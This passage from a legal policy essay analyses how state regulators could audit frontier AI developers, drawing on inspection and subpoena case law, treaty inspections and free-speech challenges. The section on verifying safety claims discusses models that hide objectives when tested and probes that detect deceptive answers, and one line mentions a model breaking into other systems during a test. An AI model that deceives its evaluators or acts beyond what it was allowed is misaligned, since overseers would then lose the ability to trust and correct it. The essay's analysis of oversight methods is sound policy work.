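Random audits could also check the private auditors that Illinois will require developers to hire. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests this could be worthwhile.

Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state. Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state could withdraw the firm's certification for inaccurate reports. But factories could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

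Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. Half, chosen at random, got four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
3. A separate team made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
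4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings had been.

To check the old system's accuracy, the researchers also repeated readings at a random sample of the other factories. Under that system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

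The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people. The factories, especially the dirtiest ones, also cut their pollution, presumably because they knew that the regulator would get better information.

Illinois forbids developers to tie an auditor's fee to the result, but this doesn't remove the main conflict of interest seen in Gujarat. An auditor who wants the client's business next year still has a reason to please it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan to pay verifiers from a common fund would address part of the problem, but developers would still choose their first verifier.

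Illinois could also repeat a random part of the auditors' work. If it redid part of two of the eight audits each year, each auditor would have a 25 percent chance of being checked, slightly above the rate in Gujarat. However, Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from repeat visits, because all four changes were made together. Illinois might get much less from adopting only one.

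Repeating a safety test is also harder than repeating a pollution reading. The second team would need the exact version of the model that the first team tested, and might still get a different result because a model's responses vary. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult if only a few firms had the skill to audit a frontier developer and some of them already worked for its competitors.

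### When a for-cause audit finds more

For-cause audits find more false claims per check than random audits when the regulator has good information. If one of 200 claims is false, a randomly chosen claim has a 0.5 percent chance of being false. If employees' tips about particular claims were right 30 percent of the time, a check based on a tip would be 60 times as likely to examine a false claim. The auditor would also be more likely to recognize that the claim was false, because the employee could say which log to look at.

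The workplace studies also support targeting. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where inspections would help most. But they based this estimate on a program that had assigned some inspections at random. The IRS likewise uses its random audits to update the formulas that select other returns for examination, which requires comparing accurate returns with inaccurate ones (IRS, *National Research Program Overview*, 2023).

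Eight developers would not produce enough data for such a formula. Several years of random checks might still show that some kinds of claim, such as those about which version of a model a company tested, fail more often than others. The regulator could then check those claims more often.

Targeting works badly when it depends on the company's own reports. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, OSHA missed many unsafe workplaces when it chose inspection sites by injury rate, including companies whose rates were low because their reports were inaccurate. An AI developer that hides its failed tests and keeps its employees quiet would look equally safe. A for-cause audit would not reach it, but a lottery would give its claims the same chance of selection as any other developer's.

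Random audits and tips will do little to find a company that files nothing unless someone notices it. GAO's lobbying audits don't look for people who failed to register, and the IRS estimates missing tax returns by comparing its records with census surveys. An AI regulator would likewise need information from outside the filings.

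## When an audit becomes a search of premises or systems

Some evidence about an AI developer exists only inside its buildings and computer systems. For example, a regulator might want to count the chips in a data center or test an unreleased model with its own questions. An administrative subpoena orders a company to hand over records, but it does not allow officials to enter the company's buildings or systems. To do that without the company's consent, they usually need a warrant.

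The state could still choose the company by lottery, because a judge can approve an inspection under a neutral plan without any sign of a violation. But a legislature must first give officials the power to inspect, and none of the three state AI laws does so.

### From a locked warehouse to a motel lobby

Seattle's fire code let the fire chief enter any building, except the inside of a home, as often as necessary. During a routine canvass of the city, an inspector asked to look inside a locked commercial warehouse. He had no warrant and no reason to think the owner was breaking the code. The owner refused, and a court convicted him and imposed a suspended $100 fine.

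The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), holding that officials need a warrant to enter, without consent, any part of a business that is not open to the public. Justice Byron White reasoned that a company can already have a judge review a subpoena before it faces a penalty, and he saw no reason to give it less protection when an inspector wants to enter.

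An OSHA inspector's visit to a plumbing and electrical company in Pocatello, Idaho, in September 1975 came closer to a random audit. The company's president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said no, and that the company had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked to see a warrant and, because the inspector had none, kept him out of the working areas.

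In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to three. White, writing again for the Court, objected that inspections without warrants gave officials in the field "almost unbridled discretion" over when to search and whom. But he also made the warrant easy to get. Instead of evidence of a violation, the agency can show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how workers are spread across industries and how often the agency wants to inspect each one. A lottery would fit well, since it leaves officials no choice over whom to search.

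OSHA's application to the trial court did not meet this standard. The agency stated that the visit was part of an inspection program, but it did not describe the program or explain why Barlow's company fell within it. A regulator that kept a record of its random draw could attach that record to its application.

White also rejected, in a footnote, the government's claim that an inspector could go through a company's safety records during a visit without a warrant. An agency may therefore be able to make a company send in a document that its inspector could not read on site without a warrant.

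The Lone Steer, a motel and restaurant in Steele, North Dakota, tried to extend *Barlow's* to subpoenas. In January 1982, Al Godes of the Labor Department phoned the motel to say he would come the next morning to check two years of payroll records. The motel's lawyer asked why. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Appellants* (1983), the Labor Department would not explain, because its power to investigate did not depend on a complaint. The lawyer then insisted on a warrant.

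Godes went to the motel anyway in February and waited in the lobby for the manager, who did not appear. After 20 to 30 minutes, he handed a subpoena to another employee. It ordered someone who knew the records to bring them to the department's office in Bismarck, about 25 miles away.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the subpoena in *Donovan v. Lone Steer, Inc.* (1984). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that *See* and *Barlow's* required warrants because officials had tried to enter, without consent, areas closed to the public. Godes had entered only a public lobby, and the subpoena did not authorize him to go further. The motel could challenge the subpoena in court as unreasonable before it faced any penalty, but it could not demand a warrant.

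### Demands on the spot

Los Angeles tried to let police inspect hotel guest registers quickly, without a subpoena or warrant. It required hotels to keep the records for 90 days and show them to any officer who asked. Police could arrest an operator who refused, and the penalty was up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the city's inspection rule 5–4. Justice Sonia Sotomayor held that a hotel must have an opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker rules on a demand before the hotel faces a penalty for refusing it. Under the city's rule, police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months, find nothing wrong, and still arrest the operator for refusing the next search.

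The ruling places little burden on an agency. An officer can give the business a chance to object by filling in a simple subpoena form, without probable cause, and a judge or hearing officer gets involved only if the business does object. The city warned that hotels would use the delay to falsify their registers. Sotomayor answered that an officer who reasonably suspected this could guard the register until the hearing, or get a warrant without telling the hotel. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought random spot checks of a guest register were plainly reasonable.

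A law that fined AI developers for each day they refused to hand over test logs on demand would have the same defect as the Los Angeles rule unless a developer could contest the demand before the fines began. The legislature could guard against tampering by requiring the company to preserve the logs once the demand arrives. The company could also deposit a digital fingerprint of the files that day.

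### Whether frontier AI is a closely regulated industry

The Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant or precompliance review in closely regulated industries, which the government supervises so heavily that business owners cannot expect much privacy. In 1982, five police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a state law that allowed such inspections. Burger had neither the license nor the record book that the law required. The officers searched the junkyard, found stolen vehicles and arrested him.

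The Court upheld the search in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Even in a closely regulated industry, it said, an inspection without a warrant must meet three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without warrants are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute is certain and regular enough in its application to substitute for a warrant, which includes limiting what inspectors may do.

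In *Patel*, the city argued that hotels were closely regulated too. Sotomayor replied that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. She wrote that "nothing inherent in the operation of hotels" created a comparable risk. Little noted in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the case also appears to have narrowed the exception.

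The best argument for adding frontier AI to the list of closely regulated industries starts with its potential danger. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed warrantless mine inspections in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) partly because mining was among the country's most hazardous industries. Three state legislatures have now passed laws about catastrophic risks from AI models. These laws cover one industry, whereas Los Angeles hotels mostly faced rules that applied to many businesses. The laws are new, but that doesn't rule out adding frontier AI to the list. In *Dewey*, the Court thought it would be absurd to consider only how long an industry had been regulated, because a new industry as dangerous as nuclear power could then never qualify.

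A developer's lawyers would answer that the states have mostly asked AI companies to describe themselves. Unlike a gun dealer, which needs a license and knows that officials may inspect its stock, a frontier developer needs no license to train a model and writes its own safety framework. The oldest of the three laws took effect only in January 2026. Under *Patel*, regulation has to be comprehensive enough to warn owners that officials will inspect their property periodically for specific purposes. The lawyers would argue that a duty to publish reports gives no such warning, and that in Illinois a private auditor, rather than an official, will make the yearly visit. They could also say that a general-purpose model, like a hotel, is dangerous only when somebody misuses it, though that is harder to maintain about a model that breaks into other companies' systems during a test.

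For now the developer has the better argument. Even if a court accepted that frontier AI was closely regulated, the inspections would still have to meet *Burger*'s conditions. Preventing mass casualties is a substantial interest, but it would be much harder to show that officials need to inspect without a warrant. A developer cannot empty a data center in the time it takes to get one. It could alter a log or swap one model for another within minutes, but officials can prevent that by getting a warrant without notifying the developer first, as Justice Sotomayor pointed out when Los Angeles made the same argument about hotel registers.

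A legislature could meet the last condition, but current laws do not. The U.S. Supreme Court found that New York's junkyard statute gave owners notice that inspections would happen, who could conduct them and what they covered. The AI laws contain nothing similar. A lottery would keep officials from picking targets, which was part of what troubled the Court about the Los Angeles rule. But a developer might object that inspections are not regular if a company may never be drawn. The dissenters in *New York v. Burger* made much the same objection to the junkyard law, and they lost. A statute that fixed the number of draws each year, the hours of inspection and the areas open to inspectors would therefore have a reasonable chance of being upheld.

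New York would gain least from such a statute because its highest court rejected *Burger*'s approach under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992). Officials enforcing the RAISE Act should therefore expect to need a warrant, whatever the federal courts decide about AI. *Patel* is less secure than it looks, since three of the five justices in the majority have left the Court, but a legislature would be unwise to design an inspection program in the hope that the Court will depart from it.

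### Copying, interviewing, inspecting and testing

None of these decisions involved a data center or an AI model, so applying them to a developer takes some guesswork. The table gives the most likely answers.

| What officials want to do | Is a subpoena enough? | What they would otherwise need |
|---|---|---|
| Copy log files | Yes, if the company makes the copies | Consent or a warrant to log in and copy the files themselves |
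| Interview staff | Yes, for testimony at a set time and place | The employee's consent to an informal talk; the company's consent or a warrant to question people in its private offices |
| Inspect a data center | No | Consent, or a warrant backed by a statute that allows inspections |
| Run new tests on an unreleased model | Probably not | Consent, or a statute that requires access for testing |

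Log files are an easy case as long as the company does the copying. If officials demanded a password and searched the servers themselves, the state might argue that *Lone Steer* applied because the officials had not physically entered anything. The developer would cite the appeals court's ruling in *Patel*, which the Supreme Court affirmed. That court treated police inspection of a hotel's guest register as a search because the register was the hotel's private property and the hotel had a right to keep others from reading it. A company has at least as strong a claim to exclude people from its servers.

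An agency can compel an interview by subpoena only if its statute covers testimony. California's Government Code does, and the subpoena in *Lone Steer* also called for someone to testify. Under such a subpoena, an engineer could have to answer questions about how her team tested a model, but at a set time and place, with a lawyer present. Officials may also phone her at home and ask her to talk. In *Barlow's*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that employees remained free to report what they saw at work, but this did not entitle inspectors to enter and look for themselves. A confidentiality agreement might make the engineer hesitate, although SB 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general.

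Officials need no warrant to observe what anyone can see from outside a data center. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court let environmental officials photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. A regulator could use satellite images to estimate how much cooling equipment a site has, but it would have to go inside to count the chips.

California judges can issue inspection warrants for routine safety inspections, but only if some other law requires or authorizes the inspection, and SB 53 does neither. Section 11181 of the Government Code, which the attorney general would use for a subpoena, also lets him inspect and copy records, but it does not mention entering a building. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act mentions premises, but the federal government would probably still need a warrant if the company refused entry, and it would have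 to show that the visit served that Act.

In a rented data center, the cloud company controls the building, but the developer may control a locked area within it. The Supreme Court held in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. By analogy, a cloud company could probably let inspectors into the corridors but not into a customer's locked area. A warrant should name the halls and equipment it covers, or inspectors might examine another business's machines.

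Testing an unreleased model is the kind of audit least like an ordinary subpoena, which demands existing records. A regulator might try to get around this by demanding a copy of the model's weights and running the tests itself. Because the weights are stored as files, this would look like a demand for records. But the weights are also the developer's most valuable asset, and a thief who took them from a state computer could use the model without its safeguards. A judge would probably find the burden of handing them over excessive if the regulator could test the model on the company's own systems.

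The FTC could consider ordering the developer to run a test and report the result. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court upheld an order to write a new report about past conduct. Requiring a new experiment goes further, and the decision does not settle whether an agency could do that.

A statute requiring official tests before a developer releases a model would be safer. In *See*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it was not questioning licensing programs that require an inspection before a company opens for business or sells a product. A court would ask whether the whole testing arrangement was reasonable. The tests would not cover models that a company uses only internally, even though the confidential quarterly summaries are about internal models.

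Illinois has avoided some of these difficulties by relying on private auditors. A developer might still challenge the audits under *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railroads because federal rules required or strongly encouraged the tests. Illinois could reply that the developer chooses the auditor and negotiates the terms, and that officials receive only a redacted report. Developers could raise the same objection to the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. If Illinois chose the auditors itself, as some reformers want in order to make them more independent, the audits would look more like government searches.

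### Why records may not settle a safety claim

A regulator that stayed outside the company's premises and systems would avoid most of these legal problems, but it would be limited in what it could learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranked by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

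They describe Level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors get more access to private information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole organization. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

A state with subpoena power could do much of a Level 2 audit by compelling documents and testimony. It would have an advantage over a private auditor, who gets only what the company agrees to provide. But Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have access to the inside of models and to how companies allocate their computing power, in proportion to the audit's scope and level. A state could answer many questions about computing power from records, but to examine the inside of a model it would need access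 to the model itself, which would require consent or new legislation.

Access to the model matters most for claims that something is absent. Suppose a developer says that its model has no hidden objectives, meaning goals that it pursues without revealing them. The usual evidence is behavioral: testers give the model tasks and examine what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such evidence cannot support the claim. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested will produce the same results as a model with no hidden objective, so collecting more results of the same kind does not help to tell them apart.

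Evidence from inside a model might help auditors detect deceptive answers. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which a linear probe, a simple program that looks for patterns in a model's internal calculations, caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But the researchers had access to the models' internals, which outside auditors generally do not get under current law.

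The probes are not yet reliable enough to decide a lawsuit either. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for examining models' internals are not yet enough on their own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, calls these methods inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to other parties. The Board thinks outsiders can verify other things now or soon, including how much computing power a developer uses, where that computing power is located, and whether the developer followed its declared testing procedures.

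Seth and Sankarapu put SB 53 in their worst category because its claims about catastrophic risk assume access that independent verifiers do not routinely have. They also say that California dropped the means of verification when it replaced the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 does not require an outside safety assessment, as they say, but it does include civil penalties, which they wrongly list among the things California dropped.

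Their argument affects what a random audit should look for. Test logs can show whether a developer ran the tests it described and reported the results accurately, and behavioral tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability. Neither can prove that the model has no hidden objectives. If a developer claimed that anyway, the state would struggle to prove the claim false, but the logs might show that the developer had no reasonable basis for it.

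### Random inspections of chemical plants

The United States already allows international inspectors to visit private factories they have chosen at random. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires countries to declare industrial plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. One is phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War that is now used to make plastics. American companies report to the Commerce Department. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's international agency, then audit some of the declared plants on site to check that the activities there match the declarations.

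The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) randomly selects plants to inspect from those that make more than 200 tonnes a year of phosgene and similar chemicals. It can use software to make the selection, which it weights to spread inspections fairly between regions and to reflect what it knows about each plant. The OPCW gives 120 hours' notice, stays for up to 24 hours, and may inspect the same plant no more than twice a year.

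Congress had to reconcile these visits with *Barlow's*. Under 22 U.S.C. 6725, the government must first ask for the company's consent, which the company may refuse for any reason or none. The government then needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. A judge must issue it promptly if a sworn statement covers certain points, including:

- that the treaty is in force and makes this plant subject to routine inspection
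- the purpose of the inspection
- the items, documents and areas that inspectors want to examine
- that the OPCW selected the site under the treaty's procedures
- the earliest start and latest finish

Nothing on the list is evidence of wrongdoing. The law is stricter about challenge inspections, which happen when another country accuses the United States of violating the treaty at a particular site. If the owner refuses one, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A warrant is therefore easier to get for a random inspection than for one based on an accusation. This makes sense after *Barlow's*, because a neutral draw protects the owner from arbitrary targeting, while an accusation singles out one site, so a judge should ask what supports it.

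A state could write a similar law for data centers. Developers would declare the sites where they train models above the compute threshold, and the state would choose which ones to visit by public lottery. If a company refused entry, the state would give a judge the statute, the record of the draw and a list of the equipment that inspectors wanted to see. Five days' notice would do little harm to a chip count, since nobody could quietly remove 30,000 chips in that time. But the count would show only what hardware was there, so inspectors would still need scheduler logs to learn what the chips had been doing.

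Inspecting models would require a shorter timetable, because a company could substitute a safer version in much less than five days. The law could require each developer to record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights when running safety tests on it. Inspectors could then confirm that they were testing the same version the developer had tested.

The treaty also offers a precedent for keeping the weights where they are. The Senate approved it in 1997 on the condition that samples taken in the United States not go to foreign laboratories for analysis. An AI law could similarly require inspectors to run all tests on the developer's machines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a technique called confidential computing that might make this easier. The developer supplies the model, the inspectors supply the test questions, and both agree on the program that will run them. Special features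 of the chip keep each side's material hidden from the other, so both learn only the result. The board warns that the technique is unlikely to withstand every attack by a national government.

Random selection from declared sites would miss an undeclared data center. The Chemical Weapons Convention fills this gap with challenge inspections. An AI law would need a comparable for-cause inspection, and the state would have to show a judge some evidence about that particular site.

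## Free-speech objections and how a challenge runs in court

An AI developer has little chance of using the First Amendment to defeat a demand for its test logs. Its chances improve if officials ask for staff messages about politics, or if the developer can show that officials are punishing it for something it said. It could also challenge the law that requires it to file reports. That challenge would be stronger against California's rules on assessing risk than against the state's rules on disclosing facts. Even a developer with a weak case may be able to delay an audit by a year or more by going to court.

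### Demands that expose private associations

First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2022 a task force set up by the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, accused groups like it of misleading women. Nobody had complained to his office about First Choice, but in 2023 he subpoenaed it for 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of everyone who had donated by any means other than one web page. Platkin later said he wanted to ask a representative sample of donors whether the group had misled them.

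First Choice sued in federal court two days before the deadline. The trial judge dismissed the case, finding that the group had not suffered an injury because no state court had yet ordered it to hand anything over. An appeals court agreed.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on April 29, 2026, in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. (Jennifer Davenport had succeeded Platkin.) Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a demand for private donor information discourages people from giving as soon as an official makes it, even if no court ever enforces it. First Choice therefore had a present injury and could sue in federal court. A promise to keep the names confidential did not change this, because donors may fear the officials who are asking for them.

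The Supreme Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. It also did not decide whether a federal judge should stay out of a dispute that a state court is already hearing, because New Jersey had not raised the point. It left open First Choice's alternative argument that a credible threat of enforcement is enough injury to sue over.

That alternative matters to AI developers because they would rarely have First Choice's kind of injury. Test logs do not name donors or members, so a demand for them is unlikely to scare anyone away from the company. If a later court accepted a credible threat as enough, a developer with some other constitutional claim might also be able to sue early.

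When a state demands donor or member lists, it must show that the demand is narrowly tailored to an important interest. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), California failed that test because it had collected the names of major donors from tens of thousands of charities and seldom used them. The Court thought the state had not seriously considered asking for the names by subpoena or audit letter when it needed them. A random audit of a few reports is closer to a subpoena or audit letter than to the bulk collection the Court rejected.

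Courts also examine subpoenas more closely when they seek information about political activity. In 1979 the political committee of the Machinists' union gave about $30,000 to groups that wanted Senator Edward Kennedy to run for president against Jimmy Carter. Carter's campaign complained to the FEC, the campaign-finance agency. The FEC then demanded the committee's internal papers about which candidates to support or oppose, as well as the name and phone number of every employee and volunteer.

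The D.C. Circuit refused to enforce the FEC's subpoena in *Federal Election Commission v. Machinists Non-Partisan Political League* (1981). Judge Patricia Wald wrote that the "highly deferential attitude" courts show toward business subpoenas did not apply to this one. She therefore ruled immediately that the FEC had no power over groups trying to draft a candidate. She added that the "official curiosity" accepted in *Morton Salt* could not justify this kind of FEC investigation, because the agency's statute required a sworn complaint first.

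Wald contrasted the union's papers with the commercial and financial data that the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission usually seek. That contrast would help an AI regulator. In 2003, Judge David Tatel called the FEC unique among federal agencies because its only purpose is to regulate constitutionally protected activity. But the stricter approach can apply to any subpoena that touches on such activity. In *Federal Election Commission v. LaRouche Campaign* (1987), the Second Circuit said such subpoenas call for "a more exacting scrutiny of the justification offered by the agency".

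### Engineering logs and political messages

Test logs and compute records are ordinary business records, and even a newspaper cannot refuse to produce such records merely because it is a newspaper. The publishers in *Oklahoma Press* argued that the First Amendment exempted them from federal wage law. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and enforced the subpoenas for their payroll records.

Messages are a harder case because a company's employees discuss test results, pending bills and elections, sometimes in the same conversation. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer honestly reported its tests for biological-weapons risk. Engineers' messages about a bad score are clearly relevant, and the company has little First Amendment basis for withholding them. But if its policy staff are planning a campaign against a new AI law, their messages about it are political speech and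 have nothing to do with the score.

Suppose an engineer writes that the score must be kept secret until after the legislature votes. The message mentions politics, but it is also evidence that someone knew about the result and had a motive to hide it. A judge could read the conversation privately and order the company to produce only that message.

The Fourth Circuit divided records in this way in *Marshall v. Stevens* (1981). Federal law requires disclosure of certain efforts to persuade employees about their bargaining rights. To check compliance, the Labor Secretary subpoenaed committees involved in a campaign over unionization at the textile company J.P. Stevens. Trial judges refused to enforce any part of the subpoenas, reasoning that enforcement would discourage people from supporting the committees. The Fourth Circuit let the committees withhold information identifying the company's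 non-supervisory employees but enforced the rest of the subpoenas.

An AI developer might likewise have to produce its test records but be able to withhold the names of employees who belong to a group campaigning for stricter AI laws. Its contacts with outside experts would probably get less protection if it had hired them to test a model, because those contacts are part of the work under audit.

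Demanding users' conversations raises a free-speech problem in addition to the privacy problem discussed under *Carpenter*. In 2010 North Carolina was auditing Amazon's sales taxes and asked for detailed records of its customers' purchases. Amazon supplied lists of the products it had sold but refused to name the buyers, because the records would then reveal which books and films each person had chosen. A federal judge in Seattle agreed in *Amazon.com v. Lay* that the First Amendment protected the names. A court would probably rule similarly if an AI auditor asked for identifiable users' chats, especially if the auditor could check the company's claim with test logs or anonymous samples.

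### When an audit would be retaliation

An agency cannot use a lawful power to punish someone for protected speech. The target generally has to prove that it engaged in such speech, that the agency's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action.

Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that X had shown major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton then investigated the group and demanded its records. Media Matters said his actions had damaged its reporting. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that barred him from enforcing the demand while the case continued. The court cited "uncontested evidence of Paxton's retaliatory motive", according to MediaPost's *Court Upholds Block On Texas AG's Probe Of Media Matters*.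 Federal judges had also blocked a similar investigation by Missouri's attorney general, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

The FTC sent Media Matters its own demand in May 2025, saying it was investigating advertising boycotts. According to an October order from the D.C. Circuit (2025), the demand included all of Media Matters' communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation. It also included every study Media Matters had made of advertising on digital platforms, with the data and code needed to repeat each one.

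Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand in August. In October, the appeals court voted two to one to leave her injunction in place, and the dissenting judge called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel.

The appeals court never issued a final ruling. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the FTC withdrew this demand and similar ones to two other groups that track online misinformation. The agency had settled related claims against major advertisers. Media Matters (2026) announced in May that the FTC had also signed an agreement never to reissue the demand or send a substantially similar one.

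A company that has publicly criticized its regulator could rely on these cases if the regulator then chose it for an audit. A genuine lottery would remove most of the argument, because the company would have received the same demand even if it had said nothing. But the lottery would not explain a request that officials later added for the company's messages about the attorney general.

Retaliation is harder to separate from an official's policy views. In May 2026 a judge found that the FTC had probably demanded records from the Endocrine Society, a group of hormone specialists, in retaliation for its guidelines on gender-related care. Later that month a judge hearing a similar case brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics doubted whether the FTC's policy statement against such care was enough to prove retaliation, according to Law360's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade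 Commission et al*. The Ninth Circuit had a similar concern in *QueerDoc* and allowed the Justice Department to pursue a president's policy goals. A court would therefore probably not find retaliation just because an attorney general had said that frontier models are dangerous, but a statement that a company will regret its lobbying could support such a finding.

### Whether the reporting duty is compelled speech

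A developer could go further and argue that the state had no right to require its disclosures in the first place. If a court agreed, the state would have no compliance to audit.

The law usually allows governments to require factual disclosures from businesses. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe him no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Under that ruling, a state may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Many lower courts have since accepted public purposes other than preventing deception, such as protecting health.

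Courts defer much less to some reporting requirements. A 2022 California law made large social media companies tell the attorney general twice a year how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech. They required a company to give its views on politically contested categories, so the state had to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The court thought California would probably fail. In a 2025 settlement, the state agreed not to enforce those provisions.

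A few weeks before *X Corp.*, the same court decided *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned a California law that more closely resembles the AI laws. It required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The Ninth Circuit held that the law probably compelled businesses to express opinions, even though the public would not see the assessments.

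The disclosures in California's SB 53 range from facts, such as a model's release date or whether the developer ran a particular test, to judgments, such as a conclusion that the model poses little catastrophic risk. The quarterly summaries in which that conclusion would appear go to a state office, not to customers. A developer would argue that the summaries are therefore as noncommercial as the reports in *X Corp.* It could add that assessing whether a chatbot might help someone build a weapon requires assessing what the chatbot might write, much as the businesses in *NetChoice* had to assess content.

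The state could answer that it lets each developer write its own safety framework, and that a model's ability to help make a pathogen is a technical question about a product. Companies have long had to report judgments about risk to regulators, including in securities filings. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, preventing mass casualties would be a compelling interest, but the state would still have to show that it could not prevent them with a narrower law.

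The factual disclosure requirements will probably survive. The duty to assess risk is more vulnerable in the Ninth Circuit, but I don't expect it to fall as easily as the social media law did, because whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is less a matter of opinion than what counts as hate speech.

The best current evidence is a lawsuit that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, filed in late 2025 over another California law. AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argues that this violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. Mondaq's *When Courts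 Become the Regulator* notes that this refusal is not a ruling that the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief supported the law because developers otherwise control what the public can learn about their systems. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an AI policy group that also supports the law, expected a decision later in 2026. A ruling for California would help SB 53's factual disclosures, but it would settle less about risk assessments, since a list of data sources requires no prediction of harm.

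A developer that wins this kind of case may still face an audit of its voluntary statements. If it advertises that its model passed every safety test, the attorney general can investigate that claim under consumer protection law, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. A regulator worried about a challenge could limit its random audits to factual claims, such as which tests a company ran and when.

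### Where a company should object first

A company normally has to take its objections to the agency before it goes to court. To challenge an FTC demand, it discusses its objections with agency staff and then files a petition to quash, usually within 20 days of receiving the demand. If it skips this process, a judge may later refuse to hear the objections.

In its *Petition to Quash or Limit Civil Investigative Demand*, for example, the American Academy of Pediatrics argued that the FTC had exceeded its authority, violated the First Amendment, acted without the necessary resolution and asked for too much. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the petition in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. Agencies have little reason to agree that their own demands are unlawful, but a company can often negotiate a narrower demand or a later deadline.

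State rules differ. In New York, a company must ask the official who issued the subpoena to withdraw or change it before it can ask a court to quash it. In California, the company can wait for the attorney general to petition a state court for an order to comply, then explain at the hearing why it refused.

A corporation cannot invoke the privilege against self-incrimination at any stage, and its managers cannot use their own privilege to protect its records. Randy Braswell owned and ran two companies when a federal grand jury demanded their books. He argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court ordered him to produce them by five votes to four, but said prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had personally done so. An engineer called to testify about her own conduct could still refuse to give answers that might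 incriminate her.

### Waiting for the agency or suing first

Most companies wait for the agency to seek enforcement. A company that sues first may get a judge it prefers and an early injunction, but it has to explain why it cannot wait.

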